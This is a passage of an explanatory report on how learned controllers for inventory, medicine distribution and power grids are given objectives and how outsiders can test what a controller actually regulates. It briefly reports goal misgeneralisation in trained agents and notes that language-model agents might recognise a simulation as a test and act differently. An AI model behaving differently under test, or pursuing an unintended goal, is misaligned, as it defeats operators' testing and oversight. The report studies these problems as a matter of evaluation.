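Selfish objectives alone don't explain why the chain failed, because the most successful shared model also learned from each agent's own costs. The difference was that it had experience of every position in the chain. A company that trains an agent only on its own warehouse may not get that experience, and its own accounts may not show that the agent is destabilising its suppliers.

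Other tests suggest that AI agents can work alongside the older rules instead of replacing them. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 1,000 stock-control problems. Language models combined with classical algorithms did better than either alone. In a classroom experiment, people working with AI earned more on average than people or AI agents on their own.

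### Learned controllers in use

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, uses a learned controller to restock real warehouses. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 the controller has managed replenishment for every product Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, which amounts to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The controller still uses an order-up-to rule, but a neural network sets the target stock level from data such as recent sales, forecasts and upcoming promotions.

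The textbook objective for such a controller adds up, over every day,

b × (units customers wanted but could not buy) + h × (units left over)

where b and h are the costs per unit. Alibaba replaced it for practical use because nobody can directly observe how many people wanted a product that had sold out. It uses the percentage of days that end with a product out of stock, and the average time that stock sits in the warehouse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the objective treats one percentage point of the first as worth about two days of the second.

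In a 2024 pilot on imported products that had been doing badly, stock spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse and the stockout rate fell by 0.83%. After the main rollout in April 2025, Xie and colleagues estimated that stock moved one to two days faster than under the old system, with no clear change in stockouts. The system at that stage therefore mainly benefited Alibaba, which estimated savings of 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Shoppers would benefit only if Alibaba passed on some of those savings through lower prices.

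A system in Sierra Leone has a more direct link to welfare. It helps officials distribute free medicines to women and young children. It uses machine learning to forecast each facility's needs and an optimiser to minimise the expected number of units that patients ask for but don't get. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) describe testing it in five randomly selected districts in 2023. They estimate that patients there received 19% more of the medicines and supplies it allocated, and 32% more at facilities that had previously run out of something. The government then extended the system nationwide, with servers costing $30 a month.

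Chung and colleagues deliberately chose not to minimise the number of stockouts. Suppose a hospital needs 100 doses, four clinics need 25 each, and only 100 doses are available. Sending them all to the clinics leaves one facility out of stock, while sending them all to the hospital leaves four. A controller that minimised stockouts would always choose the clinics. Minimising unmet doses avoids this bias, but it treats the two plans as equal because both leave 100 doses unmet, even if the hospital's patients are far more ill.

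### People who never place an order

In all of these systems, the record of demand starts when somebody tries to obtain the product. Before the new system, health facilities in Sierra Leone requested medicines based on their average consumption over the previous three months. If a clinic had 100 patients a month who needed a drug but kept receiving 60 doses, it would record consumption of 60 and request 60 more. It would receive everything it requested, but 40 patients a month would still not get the drug.

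Chung and colleagues addressed this by excluding stockout periods from the training data. Where a facility's records were poor, they also adjusted its forecast towards an estimate based on the number of women and children living nearby, calculated from census and satellite data. This estimate is crude, but it doesn't fall when patients stop coming. Alibaba's engineers estimate lost sales from the time of day when a product ran out, which can account for shoppers who arrived too late but misses people who had already stopped looking for the product.

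The record also leaves out people who can't afford the price. If a medicine costs $30, the controller can't distinguish someone who needs it badly but has only $20 from someone who isn't ill. Even in a shortage that affects everyone, people with less money may fare worse. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why it's time to spotlight the harms of supply shortages* cites an American Cancer Society finding that shortages disrupted treatment for one in ten cancer patients, but for 18% of those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

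Another problem is how to set the cost of a late order. For a single shop with the textbook objective, the cheapest policy is to stock enough to meet demand with probability b ÷ (b + h), where b is the weekly cost of a late unit and h is the weekly cost of holding one in stock. With the Beer Game's costs, that is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, whether the product is a toy or insulin. Keeping insulin available 99.5% of the time would require a b of 199 times h. A company that bases b on lost profit has no reason to set it that high for a cheap medicine. Under a fixed weekly penalty, a patient's tenth week without treatment also counts as no worse than the first. Researchers in disaster relief address this problem with "deprivation costs".

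### A shortage that the totals missed

Hospitals and suppliers often judge a supply chain by its fill rate, the share of an order that arrives. Premier's *The Warning Signs of a Drug Shortage are Already in the Data* calls anything below 80% the "danger zone". A fill rate averaged over many places can miss a local shortage. *Drug supply changes associated with a key policy on drug shortages* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 52 medicine markets in China. From April 2021 to June 2022, the typical delivery rate was 89.6%, but in the three worst-supplied provinces for each medicine it averaged 34.4%.

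Fill rates also depend on what people order. Doctors who expect a shortage may not prescribe the drug, which removes the unmet need from the figures. Becker's Hospital Review's *Most primary care physicians say drug shortages hurt care quality* describes a 2024 survey of 902 American doctors. Of the 87% who said shortages had harmed the quality of care, 63% had postponed prescribing. Some buyers instead order more than they need, hoping to receive a larger share, which makes the shortage look worse than it is.

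Even the amount of medicine that reaches patients can be a misleading measure of their welfare. Since 2023, England has been short of pancreatic enzymes, which people with pancreatic cancer or cystic fibrosis often need to digest food. No AI system managed this supply. In *Impact of the pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy (PERT) shortage on prescribing*, Varghese, Phillips and colleagues (2026) compared prescribing up to February 2026 with the earlier trend. Their figures for the four main product groups add up to about 18.0 million capsules a month for GP patients, 4% more than the trend predicted. Yet patients and clinicians reported weight loss, malnutrition, hospital admissions and interruptions to cancer treatment.

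Part of the explanation is that the capsules differ in strength. Each month, patients received 806,000 fewer capsules than expected of the most common product, which contains 25,000 units of enzyme, and 912,000 more of a 10,000-unit version. The extra weak capsules replaced less than half of the missing enzyme. Other brands made up much of the difference, but doctors were often unsure of equivalent doses. Local gaps and bad months also don't show up in a national average over 33 months. Varghese and colleagues did not count the patients who were harmed, so the size of the harm is unknown.

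CIDRAP's *US drugs with noted supply-chain risks 5 times more likely to go* describes an American study that counted a shortage only if sales fell by at least a third. England's enzyme shortage would probably not have qualified. The World Health Organization defines a shortage as supplies not meeting patients' needs, according to *Impact of Supply Chain Disruptions and Drug Shortages on Drug Utilization*. That definition is closer to what matters but much harder to measure.

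Shortages differ in how much harm they do. CADTH's *Drug Shortages and Patient Harms*, a Canadian review, found that most studies judged the replacement drug or treatment safe or acceptable, but a smaller group found worse outcomes, including more deaths. A controller that counted only units would treat both kinds of shortage alike.

### The case for the standard objective

For most goods, minimising the cost of stock and shortages serves people well. Stock sitting in a warehouse ties up money and may spoil, and customers ultimately pay for some of that. If a toy sells out, a child may be disappointed, but another shop probably has one. Investigating how much each customer needs a toy would be intrusive and a waste of the retailer's effort. The Sierra Leone system shows that a simple count of unmet units can also do a lot of good in medicine, as long as the forecasts allow for patients missing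 from the records.

Prices add some information about need. People will usually pay more for something they need urgently, and a higher price encourages manufacturers to produce more and people with milder needs to wait. Suppressing prices can do harm. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute 15 of the 52 shortages in the Chinese medicine markets mainly to prices too low to give manufacturers enough incentive. But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A government can keep the incentive and protect poorer patients by paying manufacturers an adequate price while charging patients little or nothing. The controller must then get information about need from another source, because patients' spending no longer provides it.

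## How can an outsider tell what a controller is regulating?

A city that buys a controller for its water network may never see the objective, because the supplier keeps it secret. Even if the reward function is published, the trained controller may have learned to do something else. An outsider can still learn a good deal by disturbing the system and measuring which effects the controller cancels, but much less by only watching it on ordinary days.

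### Push, and see what pushes back

William Powers, who used control theory to study human and animal behaviour, describes a test for finding which variable a system controls in *The Nature of Robots Part 4* (1979). The tester picks a quantity, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, then applies the disturbance and measures the result. If the quantity moves much less than predicted, something may be controlling it. The tester then looks for whatever is resisting the disturbance and for the sensor it relies on, and blocks that sensor. If the resistance continues, the tester has blocked the wrong sensor.

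Powers imagines a life-size statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it, because motors tilt its base the other way. Covering a nearby photocell that looks like the sensor only turns on the floodlights. The real sensors are four strain gauges in the base, and the statue tilts once the tester disconnects them.

An earlier paper gives a formula for how much of a disturbance gets through. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), the remaining effect is

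full effect ÷ (1 + G)

where G, the loop gain, measures how strongly the system's reaction opposes a change. In experiments where people steadied a marker on a screen, G was about 30, so roughly 3% of the disturbance remained.

Powers also showed why ordinary records can mislead. In one experiment, a person watched three drifting cursors and used a handle to hold one of them still. The handle's movements correlated at only about 0.1 with the controlled cursor, but at 0.995 with the invisible disturbance acting on it. Similarly, a grid's records show generation following demand closely, with little visible relation to frequency, even though the governors measure frequency. An analyst who looked for the variable most correlated with the controller's actions would pick the disturbance rather than the controlled variable.

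### The test on a simulated water network

Suppose a controller runs the pumps for a town with one district on a hill. It might be regulating the pressure at the pumping station or the pressure at the taps on the hill. A tester can connect the real control software to a simulated network and proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the pumps, open a leak in the pipe up the hill, and record how far each pressure falls.
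2. Repeat the same leak with the controller running.
3. Divide the second change by the first for each pressure.
4. Try leaks of other sizes, and disturbances that raise the pressure.
5. Freeze the reading from the suspected sensor and check that the resistance disappears.

The table gives invented results for two different controllers, in metres of water, a common unit of pressure.

| Change in pressure | Pumps frozen | Controller A | Controller B |
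|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping station | −1.0 | −0.1 | +8.5 |
| Taps on the hill | −10.0 | −9.1 | −0.5 |

Under controller A, 10% of the disturbance remains at the station and 91% on the hill. The station's pressure passes the test and the hill's fails it, so A is probably regulating the station. Controller B lets the station's pressure rise by 8.5 metres to hold the hill's pressure nearly steady. The leak is a good disturbance to use because it affects the two pressures so differently. A general fall in pressure across the town could make both controllers look alike.

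The tester has to use judgement to set the pass mark, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation of the network. A tester who measures too early may also fail a variable that a slow controller would have restored an hour later.

### Which cost makes a controller optimal?

Engineers have also tried to infer a controller's objective from its behaviour, which they call inverse optimal control. Bellman and Kalaba solved some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). A year later, Rudolf Kalman posed the general problem of finding every objective for which a given control law is optimal.

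A small example shows how the calculation works. Let x be a variable's distance from its setpoint, and suppose that

x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

so the controller halves the error at every step. Which costs of the form qx² + ru², added up over all future steps, make this the best rule?

Call the lowest possible future cost Px². The best action minimises ru² + P(x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

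u = −Px ÷ (r + P)

This matches −0.5x only if P = r. The future cost must also equal the cost of the present step plus the future cost from the next state:

Px² = qx² + r(0.5x)² + P(0.5x)²

Substituting P = r gives r = q + 0.5r, so q/r = 0.5. Both q = 1, r = 2 and q = 50, r = 100 fit. An outsider can infer the ratio of the two weights from the behaviour but not their size, which depends only on the choice of units.

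However, an outsider can infer the ratio from it only if they already know the form of the cost. The same rule is also optimal for 0.4x² + 0.4xu + u², which has a product term and is not a multiple of the others. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) proved that if the cost may include such a term, every linear system whose controller responds only to the current state is optimal for some cost. Under Kalman's stricter version, a stable controller for a system that changes continuously is optimal only if its feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Even so, calling a controller optimal is not very informative without specifying the cost.

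An analyst also cannot learn from a controller's behaviour how much weight it puts on anything it cannot change. If the quantity a controller minimises included 1,000 times the square of the gap between the East and West districts from earlier, and the controller had no switch between them, the same rule would still be best, so the analyst could not tell whether that term was included.

A good estimate of the control gain, here 0.5, is enough to predict the same controller in the same system, as *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) points out, but the cost function matters when conditions change.

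### Many rewards, one behaviour

Researchers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer the reward an agent maximises from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, never changes what an agent does. The second arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the situation an analyst has observed but different behaviour elsewhere. The analyst can resolve it by observing the agent in other situations.

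Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of a controller's reward cannot be determined from its behaviour. Suppose a grid can be in three states, with ample, tight or short supply, and the controller has four actions. A reward for each combination of state and action takes 12 numbers. The controller's behaviour consists of four probabilities in each state, which must add up to 1, so it provides only 9 independent numbers, three too few to determine the reward.

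The free numbers work like bonuses that a designer gives the controller for entering a state and takes back, adjusted for the discount factor, when it leaves. The bonus and the charge cancel, so the controller behaves the same. They generally stop cancelling if the discount factor or the system's dynamics change, so Cao and colleagues can recover the whole reward, apart from a constant, by watching the same agent under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough. Like the test for observability, it checks the rank of a matrix, which must be 5 when there are three states.

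These results assume an agent that tries every action occasionally and otherwise follows its reward closely. A trained grid controller may do neither. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that an agent's behaviour determines its reward except for such bonuses and the rewards for events that its policy never produces. If the grid is never short of power while the analyst is watching, the reward for a shortage could have any value.

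Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. An infrastructure controller must also work in emergencies, so this condition is hard to meet with records from ordinary days.

### Steady frequency or supplied people?

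An imaginary grid has 1,000 megawatts of generation and eleven districts, each using 80 megawatts on an ordinary day. One possible controller for it minimises frequency error, and another also minimises the squared length of each district's power cuts. Both objectives include a tiny penalty for each use of the switches that connect and disconnect districts.

On an ordinary day both controllers keep generation at 880 megawatts and the frequency at 50 hertz, and leave the switches alone, so a year of such days would produce identical records. The second controller holds the frequency steady because a grid collapse would cut off everyone's power.

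Now a tester simulates a cold spell. For eleven hours, each district needs 100 megawatts, or 1,100 in total, so one district must be off at any given time. Demand returns to normal for the next thirteen hours.

| | Frequency controller | Supply controller |
|---|---|---|
| First hour of the shortage | Cuts off one district | Cuts off one district |
| Next ten hours | Leaves the same district off | Moves the cut every hour |
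| After the shortage | Leaves the district off | Reconnects everyone |
| Longest power cut | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Frequency | 50 Hz | 50 Hz |

The first controller doesn't reconnect the district, though a real operator would, because the frequency is already correct and the controller's objective penalizes using the switch.

This is Powers's test with "hours without power" as the candidate variable and the shortage as the disturbance. If the controller's switches froze after the first cut, one district would be without power for 24 hours. The longest cut is still 24 hours under the frequency controller, so the variable fails the test for that controller, but it passes for the supply controller, which reduces the longest cut to about 4% of that time.

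A failed test doesn't show whether the controller lacks a meter in each district, a usable switch or a term in its objective. The tester can add the meters and the switch and run the shortage again. If the controller fails again, the objective is the likely cause.

A pass can also mislead, because a simple timer that moves the cut to another district every hour would produce the same result. To tell a timer from a controller that counts hours without power, the tester could simulate ice bringing down one district's line for six hours just before the shortage. The timer would still cut that district off when its turn came, but the controller would leave it until last. Language-model agents are harder to test because they might recognise a simulation as a test and act differently in it.

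Simulating shortages is worthwhile because real ones are rare and harmful. Texas utilities' poor ability to rotate their power cuts became clear only during the storm of February 2021.

### Goals in the eye of the observer

Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can read beliefs into any controller that stays within a set of good states. One example is a tank with a two-position pump switch. Each hour the level rises by 1 if the pump is on and falls by 1 if it is off. The switch turns the pump off when the level reaches 3 and on when it reaches 1. The system then cycles through four combinations of pump setting and level: on at 1, on at 2, off at 3, off at 2.

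An observer can attribute a belief to each switch position by listing the levels that occur with it. "On" is then the belief that the level is 1 or 2, and "off" the belief that it is 2 or 3. These beliefs also change sensibly. If the pump is on and the level is 1 or 2, the next level must be 2 or 3. A reading of 3 then rules out 2 and flips the switch to "off", whose attributed belief includes 3.

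The observer also chooses which goal to attribute to a controller. This switch's behavior fits "keep the level between 1 and 3", "never let the tank overflow" and, as long as levels 1 to 3 are enough for the town, "keep the town supplied". Likewise, if shortages never happen, an observer could say the frequency controller's goal is to keep everyone supplied and never see it fail.

These are as-if goals, descriptions that fit a system's behaviour from outside. A represented goal, as the term is used here, is a part of the system that encodes a target, so that changing this part redirects the behaviour. A thermostat's dial is one example. The tank's switch has two represented goals, the stored levels 1 and 3, and changing the 3 to a 5 will make the tank fuller. No part of the switch encodes the town's supply. Virgo and colleagues' doorstop has no represented goal, but their theorem lets an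 observer attribute a goal to it.

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective. The beliefs we attribute to a detective would change with each clue and reflect real knowledge of the case. Most controllers fall between the two. The theorem covers only systems without randomness that move in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say extending it to random ones is not straightforward. A real grid has random failures, so we can rarely guarantee that it will never leave the good states.

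### Controllers that learn a different goal

A learned controller can also acquire the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose designers reward a controller for keeping people supplied but never include a shortage in its training. Holding the frequency steady would then earn the full reward, and the controller might learn to do only that. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent outside its training conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It differs from specification gaming because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

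Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals form. They trained neural-network agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of the agents again on a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. Each agent was tested 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

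The agents behaved as if they had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the reward had not favoured either.

Agents also kept preferences from the first round of training after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about what was new. If grid controllers behave similarly, a controller trained first for steady frequency and later for fair power cuts might keep much of its first goal. A power grid is very different from coloured shapes in a maze, but a tester could check for this effect by running the shortage test before and after retraining.

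Training in varied situations helps, though random variety may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training on randomly varied mazes with a method that selects situations where the agent has high regret, meaning its result falls far short of the best possible one. If a shortage occurs in one episode out of 1,000 and a bad response loses 50 points, the average loss is only 0.05 points per episode, so training can easily fail to correct it, but the regret in the shortage episode is 50 points. Agents trained on high-regret situations misgeneralised less often, but the method did not always find the policy recommended in theory.

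### Looking inside

Someone who examines a controller should be able to see any goal represented in it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a case in which such an examination worked. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, and during training its goal was always in the top right corner of a grid with lava in a fixed place. The tree showed that the agent had learned those positions instead of looking for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they expected. They then obtained a still-readable policy that handled random positions.

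Neural networks are much harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers studying a maze-solving network found eleven internal channels that tracked the position of its target. They could partly steer the agent by editing these channels, which is good evidence that the network represented its goal. But a target in a maze has a location that researchers can search for, unlike a goal such as "no district should go without power for long". A controller might follow a rule with that effect without encoding it in any one place.

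### When talk of goals predicts behaviour

A sceptic could fairly object that goals add nothing to the description of a simple controller. Anyone who knows the tank switch's rule can predict everything it will do, whether they call 3 its upper threshold or its upper goal.

Goals become useful when the same result requires different actions. Powers describes an animal that gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If it acts to keep its food supply at a target rate, then

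presses per minute = n × (target − free pellets per minute)

If the animal's target is 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it presses 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses instead, it should press 40 times. If it then also gets one free pellet a minute, it should drop back to 20, and with two it should stop. An observer who knows the target can predict behaviour under every combination of presses required and free pellets, at least until a pellet takes so many presses that the effort itself interferes. An observer who had only a record of presses at 10 per pellet would have predicted 20 presses a minute in every case.

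Another way to test whether a goal helps predict a controller's behaviour is to block the controller's usual means of reaching it. If a thermostat's heater breaks, the thermostat will keep signalling to it. A model predictive controller with the same setpoint will switch to a second heater if its model includes one and registers the fault. An observer could predict this difference from knowing that the second controller plans towards a temperature, but not from the two controllers' behaviour on ordinary days alone.

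Nobody can work out by hand how a trained network with millions of weights will behave, so even a rough summary of its behaviour in terms of goals is valuable. Brown and Young's 24 scores per agent were such a summary, but they were still wrong for about one pair in ten. An operator who needs to know what a grid controller will do in a shortage should therefore simulate the shortage rather than rely on a goal inferred from other conditions.

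## How can human welfare be written into the objective?

Suppose that during a 48-hour cold spell, a district of 400 homes has only enough electricity for 300 at a time. Each home uses the same amount. A controller could cut off the same 100 homes for all 48 hours, or rotate the cut so that every home loses 12 hours. Unless stated otherwise, each home loses its hours in one stretch. Either way, the district loses 4,800 home-hours of supply. Designers have four main ways to represent the harm: a price on unserved energy, a penalty that rises with the time each home has been off, hard limits, and rules that help the worst-off first.

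### A price on unserved energy

The value of lost load is a price for each megawatt-hour that customers wanted and did not receive. The controller adds to its cost

Σ V × Eᵢ

where V is the price and Eᵢ is the unserved energy of home i. With one price for everyone, only the total matters, so the controller needs no information about individual homes.

Researchers usually estimate V by asking customers what they would pay to avoid a power cut, or what compensation they would accept for one. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts it at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, close to the £23,575 from a 2011 study. Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), written for a network company in north-west England, uses £22,600, which comes to £167 a day for an average household. At that rate, the 4,800 home-hours (200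 home-days) cost about £33,400, whether 100 or 400 homes lose power.

A price per megawatt-hour also ties the harm to how much electricity people use. Cutting off one home that draws 3 kilowatts costs the same as cutting off six homes that draw half a kilowatt each, though those six may draw so little because their owners can't afford to heat more than one room. Customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but NERA found a lower price per megawatt-hour in winter, because people use more electricity then. A planner who read these prices as a measure of harm would conclude that winter cuts do less harm.

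NERA also found that people now ask for less compensation for a short power cut than they did in 2011. It suggests several possible reasons, including battery-powered devices and pressure on household budgets. But people who accept less because money is tight suffer just as much from the cold.

The customer surveys behind the British figure also asked only about short interruptions, of up to four hours, according to Economic Insight. Storm Arwen in 2021 left about 40,000 British customers without power for more than three days. Economic Insight therefore adds ten costs for outages of more than 12 hours. These include £111 a day for lost heating, lighting and connectivity (the price of staying elsewhere), £75 a day for being unable to cook, £25 per working day for disrupted work, and a one-off £86 for spoiled food if the outage lasts more than 24 hours.

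Under this method, the concentrated cut costs the 400 homes £84,200 on working days and the shared cut costs them £75,600, with daily costs halved for the 12-hour cuts. The £8,600 difference comes entirely from spoiled food in 100 homes. Almost every other cost grows in proportion to time, so the method is still close to a flat price.

It also puts little weight on health. In Economic Insight's example, a highly vulnerable household with an electric car loses power for five days, at a cost of £2,304. The value of lost load alone would be £835. The risk to health from losing heating accounts for only £25 of the total. Economic Insight intends the figures as rough guides to investment, and they may be good enough for that. But a controller that used them to choose whom to cut off would give less weight to a vulnerable person's health than to a car battery.

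### A cost that rises with time

The second method adds up a harm function g over the hours hᵢ that each home has been without power:

Σ g(hᵢ)

If g is the square of the number of hours a home loses, the concentrated cut causes 100 × 48² = 230,400 units of harm and the shared cut causes 400 × 12² = 57,600. A controller that minimises this cost will rotate cuts without a separate rule, because an eleventh hour for a home that has already lost ten adds 21 units, while a first hour for another home adds 1.

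The controller now needs data on how long each home has been off, and somebody has to choose the shape of g. If harm grows with hours to the power of 1.5, the concentrated cut is twice as bad as the shared one. If the power is 2, it is four times as bad, and if the power is 3, sixteen times. For some harms the ranking reverses. Food spoils only once, so if a shortage lasted five days, cutting off each home for 30 hours would spoil the food in all 400 homes, while cutting off the same 100 homes for all five days would spoil it only in those 100. The shape of g should therefore come from evidence about each kind of harm.

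Researchers in disaster relief have tried to collect such evidence. Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, propose that relief planners minimise

social cost = logistics cost + deprivation cost

where deprivation cost is the economic value of the suffering that people endure because they lack a good or service. They compare this with cruder substitutes, such as penalties for late deliveries, limits on inequality and counts of unmet demand.

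Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*, then made what they describe as the first estimate of such a cost, for drinking water. They asked people how much they would pay in a hypothetical situation, a method called contingent valuation, and fitted a curve to the answers. The cost was not proportional to the time without water, which is evidence against a flat price. Macea, Amaya and colleagues, in *Evaluating economic impacts of water deprivation in humanitarian relief distribution*, instead gave people choices about buying water after different periods without it and inferred the cost from their choices.

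Both methods rely on people imagining what it is like to go without water, and those who have never gone two days without it may not know what they would pay for it on the third. A curve for water also doesn't show how fast harm grows in a cold house.

### The objection to pricing suffering

Some researchers think nobody should put a price on human suffering. *Pre-positioning of emergency supplies* calls the economic value of suffering controversial and hard to determine, and asks whether relief planners need it. It compares a model that minimises cost, including the cost of suffering, with one that minimises unmet demand directly. In tests on randomly generated problems and a case study of hurricanes on the US Gulf Coast, the model without a price always met at least as large a share of demand and took about as long to solve. The paper concludes that because planners can avoid putting a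 price on human life, they should.

That result is less informative than it seems, because if two models choose from the same plans, the one that minimises unmet demand can't leave more demand unmet than the other. A count of unmet demand also gives the same total, 4,800 home-hours, for both ways of cutting off the 400 homes. The count doesn't include a price, but it still involves a judgement about people's suffering, because it treats the forty-eighth hour without heat as equal to the first.

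The charge of injustice is harder to answer. Rich people can offer more to avoid hardship, so a curve based on what each group would pay gives their discomfort more weight. Planners can reduce this problem by using the same curve for everyone. Then, if a controller only shares out a fixed shortage, doubling g for every home does not change which schedule is best. The curve's level matters when the controller can also spend money to shorten the shortage, for example by running an expensive generator.

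In *A novel approach to include social costs in humanitarian objective functions*, Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues (2020) let decision makers choose how to weigh cost against suffering. Their objective puts the two on comparable scales and adds them using the chosen weight. They tested it on a hypothetical failure of Berlin's water system and found that it made the trade-off easier to understand. Stating the weight openly is more honest than hiding it in a price, although the method doesn't settle what the weight should be.

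### Hard limits

A limit requires no price or curve. The controller minimises its usual operating cost subject to

hᵢ ≤ H for every home, and hᵢ = 0 for every critical user

With a limit H of 24 hours per home, the controller may not cut off 100 homes for 48 hours. It may cut off every home for 12 hours or 200 homes for 24, and the limit does not rank one above the other. The controller needs a record of how long each home has been off and a list of critical users. People can understand a limit and check afterwards whether the operator kept to it.

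A severe enough shortage makes limits impossible to meet. With H at 12, the 400 homes can absorb at most 4,800 home-hours. If the shortage is a quarter larger, at 6,000, no schedule can meet the limit, and the controller still has to cut somebody off. Designers usually prepare for this by letting the controller exceed the limit, with a large penalty for each hour over.

But penalizing every excess hour equally brings back the original problem. If all 400 homes lose 15 hours, the excess over the 12-hour limit is 400 × 3 = 1,200 hours. If 300 homes lose 12 hours and the other 100 lose 24, it is also 1,200. Squaring each home's excess before adding gives 3,600 for the first plan and 14,400 for the second. So a limit needs a penalty that grows faster than the excess, for days when the limit can't be met.

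Limits are also weaker when a controller learns them. The constrained training that Pan and colleagues used keeps the average number of violations low, but it does not guarantee that the limits will hold for any particular household.

### Helping the worst-off first

Leximin ranks plans by the worst-off person's outcome, breaking ties by the second worst-off person's, and so on. To compare two plans, the controller sorts each plan's outcomes from worst to best and chooses the plan with the better outcome at the first difference. If the outcome is hours of power during the 48-hour shortage, the concentrated cut gives 100 people 0 hours and 300 people 48, while the shared cut gives all 400 people 36. The worst outcomes are 0 and 36, so the controller chooses the shared cut.

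*Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) applies leximin to sharing electricity in places such as Nigeria, where demand regularly exceeds supply. In its small example, three households need 2 kilowatts each and the supply is 4 kilowatts. Household 3 has its own line, but household 2 gets its power through household 1, so it can be on only when household 1 is on. The best schedule connects household 1 all the time and the other two for half the time each. Household 1 gets twice as much as its neighbours, but taking power away from it would not help them.

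Finding the best schedule for a large network is difficult. Suppose the supply is exactly half of total demand, and the operator wants everyone connected at least half the time. Meeting that target uses all of the supply at every moment, so the connected homes' demands must always add up to exactly half the total. Deciding whether such a group of homes exists is a classic problem with no known fast general method. Hartman and colleagues give an algorithm for networks that branch like a tree, as many local grids do. It can get as close to the leximin schedule as the operator wants, but getting closer takes more computing time.

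The model assumes that a household gains nothing when only part of its demand is met, and that it cares only about the total time it is connected. It also takes each household's demand as a given input rather than relying on households to report it, so no household can gain by exaggerating.

Leximin can impose large losses on other homes for a small gain to the worst-off home. It would give that home an extra minute even if each of the other 399 homes lost an hour, as long as they remained better off. Minimizing a squared cost would rule out that trade in most cases.

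### Homes with medical equipment

Suppose that 20 of the 400 homes have medical equipment, such as an oxygen machine, with a battery that lasts four hours. The shared cut drains all 20 batteries. If the controller instead cuts power to 100 randomly chosen homes for 48 hours, it drains five of them on average. The shared cut has a quarter of the squared cost but endangers four times as many patients.

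Each method can give the medical homes priority. The table shows how many hours each kind of home would lose, with and without a weight of ten.

| Objective | 380 ordinary homes | 20 medical homes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price | Any split | Any split |
| Flat price, ten times higher for medical homes | Any split of 4,800 home-hours | 0 |
| Squared hours | 12 | 12 |
| Squared hours, medical homes' harm multiplied by ten | 12.6 | 1.3 |
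| Limit of 12 hours, medical homes never cut | No schedule complies; 12.6 needed | 0 |
| Leximin on hours of power lost | 12 | 12 |
| Leximin, each hour lost by a medical home counted as ten | 12.6 | 1.3 |

Protecting the medical homes completely leaves each ordinary home without power for about 38 more minutes. The weight need not be exact, because with the squared cost or leximin, any weight above about 3.1 keeps the medical homes within their four hours of battery. People who disagree over whether it should be 10 or 100 can therefore agree on the schedule.

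Two practical details matter as much as the choice of formula. As written, the formulas count total hours, but twelve one-hour cuts with time to recharge between them would be much safer for these patients than one 12-hour cut. Also, many utilities can switch off only whole circuits. If the district has ten circuits of 40 homes and the medical homes are on eight of them, protecting all eight leaves 80 homes to take all 4,800 home-hours of cuts. Each would have to go without power for 60 hours in a 48-hour shortage, which is impossible. Lending 20 larger batteries would probably do more good than any change to the objective.

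### Fair restoration on test networks

Researchers have started to test such objectives on simulated grids, mostly for repairs after storms. Their controllers are optimisation programs, but a learned controller could use the same objectives.

*Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test network with 33 connection points. A disaster has broken six lines and split the network into seven areas, and a small repair crew has 24 hours to work. The baseline plan minimises the cost of generation plus the cost of unserved energy, priced at the value of lost load. It repairs the lines that restore the most demand, so one area with low demand and no generator of its own has no power for 17 hours.

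The fairer plans maximise

Σ yᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1−α)

where yᵢ is the average share of its demand that point i receives. (When α is 1, the formula becomes a sum of logarithms.) As α approaches zero, this is a simple sum of the shares. Larger values give more weight to badly served points, and in the limit only the worst-served point matters.

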